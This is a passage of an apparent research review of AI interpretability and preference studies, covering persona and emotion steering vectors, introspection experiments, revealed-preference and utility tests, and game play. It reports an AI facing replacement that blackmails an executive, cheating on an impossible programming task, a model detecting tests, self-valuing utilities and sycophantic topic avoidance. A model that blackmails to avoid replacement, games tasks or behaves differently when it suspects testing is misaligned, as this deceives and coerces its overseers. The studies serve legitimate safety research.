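Chen and colleagues also trained the models further on various flawed datasets and measured how far their activations moved along each direction. This movement correlated with the change in the matching trait (0.76 to 0.97), but also with changes in the other traits (0.34 to 0.86), so the three directions do not measure fully separate traits.

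The researchers also added the evil direction to the activations during this further training and removed it afterwards. Surprisingly, this left the models less evil than they would have been without it, probably because the added vector already produced the shift that the data would otherwise have trained into the weights, so the weights changed less.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt it. The team averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral text varied most.

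The vectors responded to meaning, not only to emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams increased the "terrified" score in the later layers.

The vectors' arrangement also resembled the one psychologists find when people rate emotions. Its main axis ran from unpleasant to pleasant and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. Sofroniew and colleagues give this resemblance little weight because they expect that simpler programs, or even the emotion words alone, would produce a similar arrangement.

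They then asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, and turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read the name of an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, this means that an activity the model had chosen over another half the time would now be chosen about 77 percent of the time. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points.

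Two further tests concerned misbehaviour. In the first, the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version suspected it was being tested so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. In the second, the model is given a programming task that it can't complete without cheating. In the table, a strength of 0.05 means the added vector was 5 percent as long as a typical residual-stream vector.

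| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

These effects are large and don't come from just any disturbance, because steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. The "sad" result also shows that unpleasantness alone does not cause blackmail.

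When the model cheated after being steered towards "desperate", its text showed no clear sign of emotion, so someone reading only the transcript would have missed the vector's influence. Steering away from "calm" was easier to spot because the model wrote in capitals and interrupted itself.

### Whose emotion it is

The same vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, and they mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, so their activity does not establish that the model was desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions for the emotions of the present speaker and of the other speaker, but neither set was specific to the Assistant, the character that the model plays in conversation.

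They also looked for a lasting emotional state that would be present even while a character talked about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention their emotion. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

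This illustrates why new inputs should differ in kind from the ones that produced the direction. It does not rule out a lasting state, because a transformer can recover an emotion from earlier tokens when needed, without keeping it active throughout.

### What steering leaves open

A behavioural experiment can show that an urgent deadline makes a model cheat more often. Researchers can then use steering to show that a particular direction in the activations influences the cheating, which gives developers a direction they can monitor or change.

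Steering doesn't establish that the direction's label is right. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the pattern inside the model, from its content, what the pattern stands for. Steering acts on the vehicle. The content of "desperate" comes from the stories that the researchers requested, and stories about desperate people also tend to involve deadlines, danger and a lack of options. The vector made "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, as well as "desperate".

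If urgency alone explains the cheating, a direction taken from stories about urgent but hopeful situations, such as a runner close to winning a race, should have the same effect. A researcher could compare the effects of the two directions.

Steering can also push activations beyond their normal range, so researchers need evidence from runs without steering to show that a direction matters in ordinary use. Sofroniew and colleagues found some evidence of this kind: prompts that led to more blackmail also had higher "desperate" scores. But they used only six prompts, and running each one 50 times does little to make up for having so few.

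### A workspace of unspoken words

So far researchers have had to decide in advance which construct to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead looked for anything the model could put into words. They took the idea from global workspace theory, a theory of how some information in the brain becomes conscious.

According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without our noticing them. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. The workspace holds very little at a time, so information has to compete for entry. A person can drive a familiar road while planning dinner, but will find it hard to plan dinner and solve a crossword at the same time.

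Researchers usually expect such information to have five properties. People can report it, call it up or dismiss it at will, reason with it step by step, and use it for many different tasks. It is also a small selection of what the brain is processing.

To find reportable information in a model, Gurnee and colleagues asked how a tiny change to an activation would affect what the model says, now or later. For layer ℓ they calculated

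J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer and the same or a later token t′. The derivative measures how much h_final,t′ changes when h_ℓ,t changes slightly. The average runs over token positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ estimates its usual effect on the last layer, and the model's output step then turns that estimate into a ranked list of words.

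The averaging separates the model's general readiness to say a word from the way it uses an activation in one particular text. The team calls the tool the Jacobian lens. The J-space is its name for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can describe.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, its answer contained only the count. In the middle layers, the lens listed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed. None of the progress words appeared in the prompt or the answer.

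Gurnee and colleagues selected these directions only for being reportable, then found that they had the other four properties too, so the selection does not explain those four. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still produce fluent text and make many automatic inferences, but it did poorly on more complicated reasoning.

The team also tested the idea by training a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and words like "honest" appeared in its J-space. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement.

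The lens partly avoids the labelling problem because its labels come from the model's vocabulary. But it finds only concepts that fit into a single token, and the word an activation promotes most on average may poorly describe its effect in a particular text.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain's global workspace, see several close similarities to it in Claude (Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*). There are also clear differences. The brain's workspace sends information back through loops, whereas a transformer passes it forward through the layers once per token. It is also unclear whether anything in the model corresponds to the sudden "ignition" with which information enters the human workspace.

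The comparison concerns what philosophers call access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any experience accompanies it.

### Asking a model what it notices

A model with reportable internal states might be able to report them accurately, but conversation can't settle this, because a model can imitate people describing their thoughts. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) adds that some philosophers and psychologists link human introspection closely to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion.

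In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether a model could detect a concept added to its activations. To make a vector for bread, for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations as it prepared to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. Lindsey added the vector on some trials and nothing on others, so the right answer was known in advance.

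Lindsey's definition of introspection requires the model's answer to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. The model must not have worked out the answer by reading its own words, and it must register the state before naming it. If an injection makes a model more likely to say "love", the model might begin "I am thinking about" and then complete the sentence with "love" without having recognised anything. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept.

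Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. These are the main results for Opus 4.1.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No injection | No false alarms in 100 trials |
| Concept injected at the best layer and strength | Noticed and named in about 20% of trials |
| Random vector, much stronger | 9 of 100 trials |
| Prompt that lets the model name a concept either way | 18% of 50 trials |
| Concept injected, but the prompt only asks about "anything unusual" | 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection |

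There were no false alarms in 100 trials, but the actual rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. The 20 percent detection rate is for the layer and strength that worked best, so it is slightly optimistic. If half of all trials had an injection, a model with these rates would be right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a model that always answered no.

Lindsey also checked whether injection makes the model more likely to say yes to any question. The same vectors did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. The vector might also have pushed the model to mention bread, with the model reporting an injection only because that let it do so. Lindsey tested this with the prompt that let the model name a concept whether or not it reported an injection.

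Noticing an injection is more impressive than naming the injected concept, because a vector for bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread anyway. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes an argument that noticing is harder to explain away, since a bread vector has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

In another experiment, which didn't ask for introspection, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" before the reply, the model more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect.

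The model evidently used its earlier activations to determine whether the word was its own. Its explanation was still false, because it had no information about the injection. A model can therefore have some access to its own states and describe them wrongly in the same answer.

### Noticing without knowing what

Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, confirmed that large open models can detect an injection, but found that they often name the wrong concept. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B, which was much better at estimating an injection's strength than at identifying the concept. Lindsey's results already suggested this, because injecting reversed concept vectors worked about as well as injecting the originals, even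 though a reversed vector has no obvious meaning.

The likely explanation is a general mechanism that detects unusual activity. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* finds that this detection depends on many neurons working together and comes from the later stages of training, not from learning to predict text. Suppressing the directions that make a model refuse requests improved detection considerably, which suggests that training stops some models from reporting what they detect.

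How well a model detects injections depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, as questionnaire answers did. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-weight Qwen model detected 0.3 percent of injections by default and 39.9 percent when the prompt explained how introspection in models might work. In a 70-billion-weight Llama model, a similar explanation reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

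The most damaging criticism is that models may be detecting that something is odd, whether or not it is in their internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) compared injections with matched changes to the input text and found that models could not reliably tell them apart, so noticing an injection doesn't show that a model can look inward. *Introspection or entropy?* compared the introspection question with unrelated factual ones in open models and concluded that the models' reports don't meet the conditions for introspection. Lindsey's control found no general shift towards answering yes in Opus 4.1, so the larger model may differ, or the two tests may not be equally sensitive.

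A better test might ask the model where the injection happened. A commenter on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. A tendency to answer yes wouldn't help the model here, and guessing would be right only 20 percent of the time. The commenter reports that larger models are more accurate. However, a model that detected only that something was odd could still pass, so the test would need a version in which one of the other sentences was worded strangely.

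Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran the published experiments on many models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models, and that laboratories with private models should have to show that theirs are different. This seems fair, as there is good evidence that models can detect unusual activity but only weak evidence that they can tell what they are thinking.

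The evidence for self-knowledge is weaker still for feelings. Some of Lindsey's transcripts include claims of an emotional reaction to the injection, but the experiment could not check them. When a model says that it is anxious, there is no known right answer to compare the claim with.

### Psychological words

The case for using words like "desperate" is that they help people predict what a model will do. A developer who hears that a "desperate" vector is active can guess that the model may start to cut corners, and in these experiments the guess would be right. A neutral name such as "vector 112" would give the developer no basis for that guess. Models learn from text by and about people, so it is not surprising if human categories fit some of what they learn.

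Sofroniew and colleagues argue that these vectors matter even if, as some people object, they are only part of a character that the model is playing. The character answers emails and writes code, so whatever shapes the character shapes what the model does. They use the term "functional emotions" for states that influence the model's behaviour as emotions influence people's, and say that this implies nothing about whether the model feels anything.

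Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, doubts that even the word "functional" is justified. In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation all at once. A frightened person stops reading, looks for the exit and decides quickly. Goldenberg argues that Claude's representations alter its output without this kind of reorganisation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly holds that the evidence supports concepts of emotions, not complete artificial emotions. A novelist also needs a concept of despair to write a desperate character, but need not feel despair while writing.

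Knowing what function a state performs doesn't settle whether the model feels anything, since people who disagree about that can agree on every steering result. Ordinary readers will still take "the model was desperate" as a claim about feeling, even if the researchers say they mean only the state's function.

Psychological words can also mislead people about behaviour. Steering the model towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but also made it more sycophantic, even though calm sounds like a quality any developer would want more of.

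## Inferring preferences from choices

Economists can study what a subject wants by inferring how it ranks its options from what it chose and what else was available. They can do this without using words such as "calm" or "desperate". Paul Samuelson laid the groundwork for this method, called revealed preference, in 1938.

### What consistency requires

If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable, the shopper must rank the first at least as high as the second. If the second was cheaper, the shopper must rank the first strictly higher, because they could have bought the second and spent the change on more of something. These rankings can be chained, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. The standard test of consistency, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, requires that when a chain of purchases implies that A ranks at least as high as B,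 no purchase implies that B ranks strictly above A.

Suppose a language model has 10 dollars to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost 1 dollar and pears cost 2, it buys 2 apples and 4 pears. When apples cost 2 dollars and pears cost 1, it buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

| Bundle | Cost at prices (1, 2) | Cost at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 4 pears | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| 4 apples, 2 pears | 8 | 10 (bought) |

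Each time, the model could have bought the other bundle and had 2 dollars left. The first purchase implies that it strictly prefers the pear-heavy bundle, and the second implies that it strictly prefers the other, so no utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can produce both purchases.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases passes the test exactly when some such utility function could have produced it. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a failure therefore rules out every such function, and a pass means that no further test of the same data can rule them all out. The function is not unique. If the model had bought (4, 3) and then (3, 4), each bundle would have cost 11 at the other's prices, and there would be no conflict. One function that fits these purchases assigns each bundle its cost at whichever of the two price lists makes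 it cheaper, but many others fit equally well.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious a conflict between choices is. A rejected bundle counts as worse than the chosen one only if it cost less than a fraction e of the money spent, and the index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In the example, both rejected bundles cost 8 out of the 10 spent, so the index is 0.8. Roughly, the model's choices are consistent if we allow it to waste a fifth of its money.

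### The score of a random chooser

A high index means little if the test is easy to pass. Suppose someone spends 10 dollars at each of the two price lists by picking a random point on each budget line. The purchases conflict only if the first contains fewer than 3⅓ apples and the second fewer than 3⅓ pears. Each has a probability of one third, so both happen one time in nine, and a random chooser would get a perfect score 89 percent of the time. More budgets make contradictions harder to avoid, provided their lines cross. Researchers check how easy a test is to pass by simulating random choosers on the same budgets they give to their subjects.

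### GPT-3.5 with a budget

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 budgets with random prices. For each budget, the model divided 100 points between two goods. The goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The team ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated the axiom.

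The table gives the average index, including two variations for GPT-3.5. One stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point. The other offered 11 ready-made bundles from each budget line.

| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | Prices restated | 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
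| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people. Restating the prices didn't change what it could afford, but it almost stopped responding to prices in two of the four versions. In the version with a stranger, it tended to buy more of whichever good was more expensive. The same changes also made people less consistent, but the effect was smaller.

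Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to the original choices. A weight of 0.5 means that both goods matter equally, and GPT-3.5's weights in the four versions were 0.508, 0.504, 0.512 and 0.501, while people's ranged from 0.513 to 0.735. GPT-3.5's willingness to switch to the cheaper good was also nearly the same in all four versions. It seems to have handled two goods with prices in much the same way whether the second good was tomatoes or a stranger's income. Its choices were consistent, but they provide little evidence about its attitude to risk or generosity.

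GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports that newer models make coherent choices about risk and return when given portfolios of assets. It treats this coherence as separate from being unaffected by irrelevant details. The models differ enough in risk aversion that they would invest the same money differently. Andrews cites work in which giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its budget choices much less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

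### Utilities from paired choices

Most things people want to know about a model's preferences don't come with prices. Researchers can instead offer two outcomes at a time. Since the model may answer differently when asked again, they use a random-utility model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw, so it chooses x over y with probability

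P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

In the coffee example, suppose one cup today has μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.6, and two cups next week have μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.8. The denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and Φ(0.8) ≈ 0.79, so the model chooses the one cup today 79 percent of the time. If both standard deviations doubled, the figure would drop to 66 percent.

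A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best match the recorded choices. The search always finds some values, so the test is whether they predict choices that were not used in the search. They can't if the choices are repeatedly circular, as with the three coffee offers, where the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first.

### Utility engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this to 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and some AIs becoming citizens of Japan. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B". The team asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Since 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, they tested only a sample, concentrating on pairs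 whose utilities looked close.

The fitted utilities predicted unseen choices better in larger models. Cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer with scale and fell below 1 percent in the largest models. Random choices would produce them 25 percent of the time. The larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. They concluded that value systems emerge in language models with scale.

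"Utility Engineering" reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which is the paper's most disputed finding. This exchange rate was calculated by measuring GPT-4o's utility for saving N people from various countries and fitting the curve U = a ln N + b for each country. The paper also reports that GPT-4o's utility was higher for its own wellbeing than for that of a middle-class American.

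The logarithm makes these rates look dramatic. If two countries have the same slope a and their values of b differ by g, the exchange rate is exp(g/a). A gap of 0.5 gives a rate of about 1.6 lives for one when the slope is 1, but about 12 for one when the slope is 0.2. A model whose choices depend only weakly on the number of lives can therefore have a large exchange rate even if it only slightly favors one country.

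### When the model may decline to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries came from forcing a choice. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of the same 11 countries. It ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included that option.

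This is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-4o has deeply ingrained views about whose life is worth more, but it doesn't show that the model has no such preference. Anyone who knows the socially approved answer will pick "no preference" when it is offered, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences if asked outright. The forced choices could reflect a real tendency that affects the model's answer only when no other consideration settles it. A better test would offer a choice between saving ten lives in one country and one life in another, and keep the neutral option, because valuing everyone equally would then favour saving the ten.

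Khan and colleagues also found that reversing the order of survey options, or asking for a number instead of the option's text, often moved models' answers by more than the typical difference between the answers of two countries' populations. *Utility Engineering* had tried to address this kind of objection in advance by translating its questions into six other languages, adding typos, rewording the question, relabelling the options and burying the question in software logs. GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. This is good evidence that the overall ranking of 500 very different outcomes is stable. It is weaker evidence that close comparisons are stable, because easy cases, such as ranking an asteroid impact near the bottom, can keep the correlation high.

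Their reply about option order is weaker. When two outcomes were close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in both orders and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". The team interpret this as how the models express indifference, because averaging over both orders makes the utilities predict better. But averaging would also help if the models simply had a habit of picking one letter. It can even hide a preference: if a model slightly prefers x but has a stronger tendency to answer "A", it will say "A" in both orders, and averaging will produce a tie.

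### More of a good thing

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes. In each comparison, the share of times the model chooses a version over the other outcome should never fall as the versions become more desirable.

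On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 percent of these curves passed. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1 percent. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time, so unclear wording doesn't explain the failures. But the test is strict enough to fail a curve for a single small dip, and a curve that never falls still fitted the data well, with an average R² of 0.93. The choices generally follow the amount of a good thing on offer, but not reliably enough to predict every small step.

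Coherence also didn't rise steadily with size. These are the shares of curves that passed in three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but going from Mini to Standard lowered the share that passed. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that developers may make small models more coherent by training them on the outputs of larger ones.

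### Preferences without effort

All these experiments involve outcomes that will not happen. Economists call such answers stated preferences and trust them less than choices with consequences. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' general principles with their decisions in concrete but hypothetical scenarios, such as a runaway trolley. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) describes a game in which a model could earn more points by accepting a penalty such as its own shutdown, though the shutdown also existed only in the prompt. GPT-4o responded systematically to rising stakes in all six kinds of trade-off, but the newer GPT-5 did so in only three, which doesn't fit a simple account in which coherence grows with capability.

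Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model produces better work when promised an outcome it prefers. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94 percent of unseen choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Other models judged pairs of texts without seeing the promise.

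| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked reward against low-ranked reward | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The rewards made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges noticed. The last row shows that the promised outcome can affect the work when it is harmful enough. In most of the main comparison, though, both rewards were good things, such as saving people of one nationality or another, and the models may not have believed in the sponsor. Even so, a ranking that predicts 94 percent of choices but has no detectable effect on effort is not much like what people usually mean by wanting something. Zhou and Ackerman note that Slama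 and colleagues had earlier found a similar split, in which preferences predicted models' advice about donations and some of their refusals but had mixed or no effects on their performance.

### Letting models pick their work

Experimenters can study choice as economists do by making the subject bear the consequences of what it chooses. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they picked.

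In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of a task, one with twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models usually chose the version with fewer items more often for the tedious ones, and more capable models showed a larger gap. The researchers call this tedium aversion, but the tedious tasks also had right and wrong answers, unlike the creative ones. A model trained to be accurate might pick the shorter list because sorting 80 words gives it fewer chances to make a mistake than sorting 160. Offering tedious work that models never get wrong, such as repeatedly copying out a short list, would help to separate the two explanations.

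In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They preferred explaining concepts and troubleshooting to making ethical judgements and recommending products. They also tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. These questions scored 310 Elo points lower than otherwise similar ones, so a model would choose them over those only about 14 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues see this as a hidden form of sycophancy, in which the model avoids the subject instead of flattering the user.

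The strongest preference was for what they call leisure questions, which nearly every model ranked first. They made these by letting models write freely, then having a language model compose questions that would elicit similar texts. The competing questions came from Quora. Since the models also preferred well-written prompts, they may have favored the leisure questions partly because a language model wrote them.

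In the third experiment, models chose between pieces of professional work. Technical and scientific services ranked near the top and real estate at the bottom, though choices varied more between models for this work than for questions.

More capable models made circular choices among questions less often (r = −0.67), which agrees with *Utility Engineering*. The trend for jobs mostly disappeared when the researchers left out models that strongly favored the first or second option, so part of the apparent rise in coherence comes from weak models answering by position. This may help to reconcile the results with those of Ajayi and colleagues. Across a range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, the weakest models can hardly follow the question, and coherence rises as models become able to do so. Among competent models, size may matter much less.

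Developers run similar studies. Anthropic has reported the task choices of several Claude models in the documents released with them. According to Wang and colleagues, these reports cover how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent a task is, and how much agency it involves. Developers could also investigate where a preference comes from, because they can run the same choices on every intermediate version of a model. Wang and colleagues could not test whether an aversion to real estate comes from text on the internet or from later training, because they had no access to the models from before that training.

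These choices have more consequence than survey answers because the model has to do the task it chooses, but the task is a burden only if the model minds the work, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. Economists can avoid this circularity with human subjects by paying them money, which nearly everyone wants. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, and the failed incentives in Zhou and Ackerman's study suggest that finding one will not be easy.

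### Utilities and mechanisms

A program that always picks the option with more letters will pass every consistency test on paired choices. A utility function equal to the number of letters fits its choices perfectly, even though the program ignores what the options mean. Likewise, Afriat's theorem shows only that a consistent shopper behaves as if maximising some function. A fitted utility summarises the choices a model made in the situations researchers sampled. Evidence that the network itself computes anything like that utility has to come from its activations.

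As a first step, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the activations its description produces in the model. The probes were more accurate in larger models. But a probe could predict the utility of "an asteroid hits Earth" from activations that encode that the sentence describes a disaster, whether or not the model uses that information when it chooses.

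*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) fitted utilities to the choices that Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, made among thousands of tasks, then trained a probe on the model's activations to predict those utilities. The probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 on unseen tasks and at 0.83 on topics left out of the training. A probe trained on a separate network that only encodes the content of a text did worse.

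Gilg and colleagues then told the model to play an evil character. The probe had scored harmful answers 4.52 points below harmless ones under the default prompt, but it scored them 1.15 points above with the evil character. The comparison probe, applied to the same conversations, still scored harmful answers lower. The direction they found therefore seems to follow what the current character favours and not just what the text is about.

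They also added the direction to the activations on one task's words and subtracted it on the other's. As the steering strength went from its most negative value to its most positive, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is much better evidence than a good fit, though the steering result comes from one model and the team chose the range of strengths after looking at the results. A signal that meant "do this next" might also change the choice in this way, but the results with the evil character count against that explanation, because there the probe scored answers that were already written.

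So Gemma appears to represent how favourable a task is and to use this when it chooses. This doesn't show that it stores a utility for every outcome and compares two of them, although the formula with Φ might suggest that. The utilities also depend on the prompt. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, even though the weights were the same, and the default assistant's probe predicted them at only 0.24. A ranking measured under the default prompt would therefore be a poor guide to what the same network chooses under a different one.

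## Game theory: strategic play and dividing credit among components

In the experiments on preferences, the outcome depended only on what the model chose. Game theory is the mathematics of situations where the outcome also depends on what others choose. Researchers use it to study models as players and to divide the credit for a network's output among its parts.

### Two games

Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play simple games for ten rounds against one another and against fixed strategies (*Playing repeated games with large language models*, 2025). One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each cell gives the player's points, then the partner's.

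| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Player defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

A player gets more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (10 instead of 8) or defects (5 instead of 0). But if both players defect, they get 5 each, when they could have had 8 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

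Repeating the game ten times doesn't change the prediction if both players know when it ends. Nobody can punish a defection in round 10, so both defect then. Cooperating in round 9 therefore can't secure cooperation in round 10, so both defect in round 9 too, and so on back to round 1. This argument is called backward induction.

It fails if the players don't know which round is the last. Suppose another round follows with probability δ, and each player threatens to defect forever after a single defection. Cooperating earns 8 per round, while defecting earns 10 once and 5 per round afterwards. Cooperation is worthwhile if

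8/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 0.4.

The other game, the Battle of the Sexes, is about coordination. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet.

| | Partner picks football | Partner picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Player picks football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Player picks ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, so the theory doesn't predict which one will occur. People often take turns, which gives each player 85 points over ten rounds.

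### GPT-4 as a player

GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma because it was unforgiving. Against a partner that defected once and then always cooperated, it cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. This earned it 90 points, compared with 72 if it had cooperated throughout, but left the partner with 10. GPT-4 began cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player might make mistakes.

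GPT-4 was just as inflexible in the Battle of the Sexes, which lowered its score. Against a partner that alternated, it chose its own preferred option every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds and GPT-4 scored 50 points.

When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its alternating partner's next move, however, its predictions were right from round 5 onwards. Asking for a prediction before each choice made GPT-4 alternate too, and the share of rounds in which their choices matched rose to 80 percent. In another experiment, 195 people played against GPT-4 with or without this step. People scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes when GPT-4 predicted first, and they more often took it for a human. Their scores in the prisoner's dilemma hardly changed.

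GPT-4's defections in the prisoner's dilemma mostly matched the equilibrium, but it probably did not use backward induction. It played no differently in the final round or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue.

### Tournaments with an uncertain end

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Their main tournaments had 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After every phase, the number of copies of each strategy was multiplied by

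(its average score per move / the average over all strategies)²

and rounded to keep the total at 24. A strategy that scored 10 percent above average therefore grew by 21 percent before rounding.

Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector received 5 and the other player 0. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. That chance was 90 or 75 percent in most of the tournaments but 25 percent in one.

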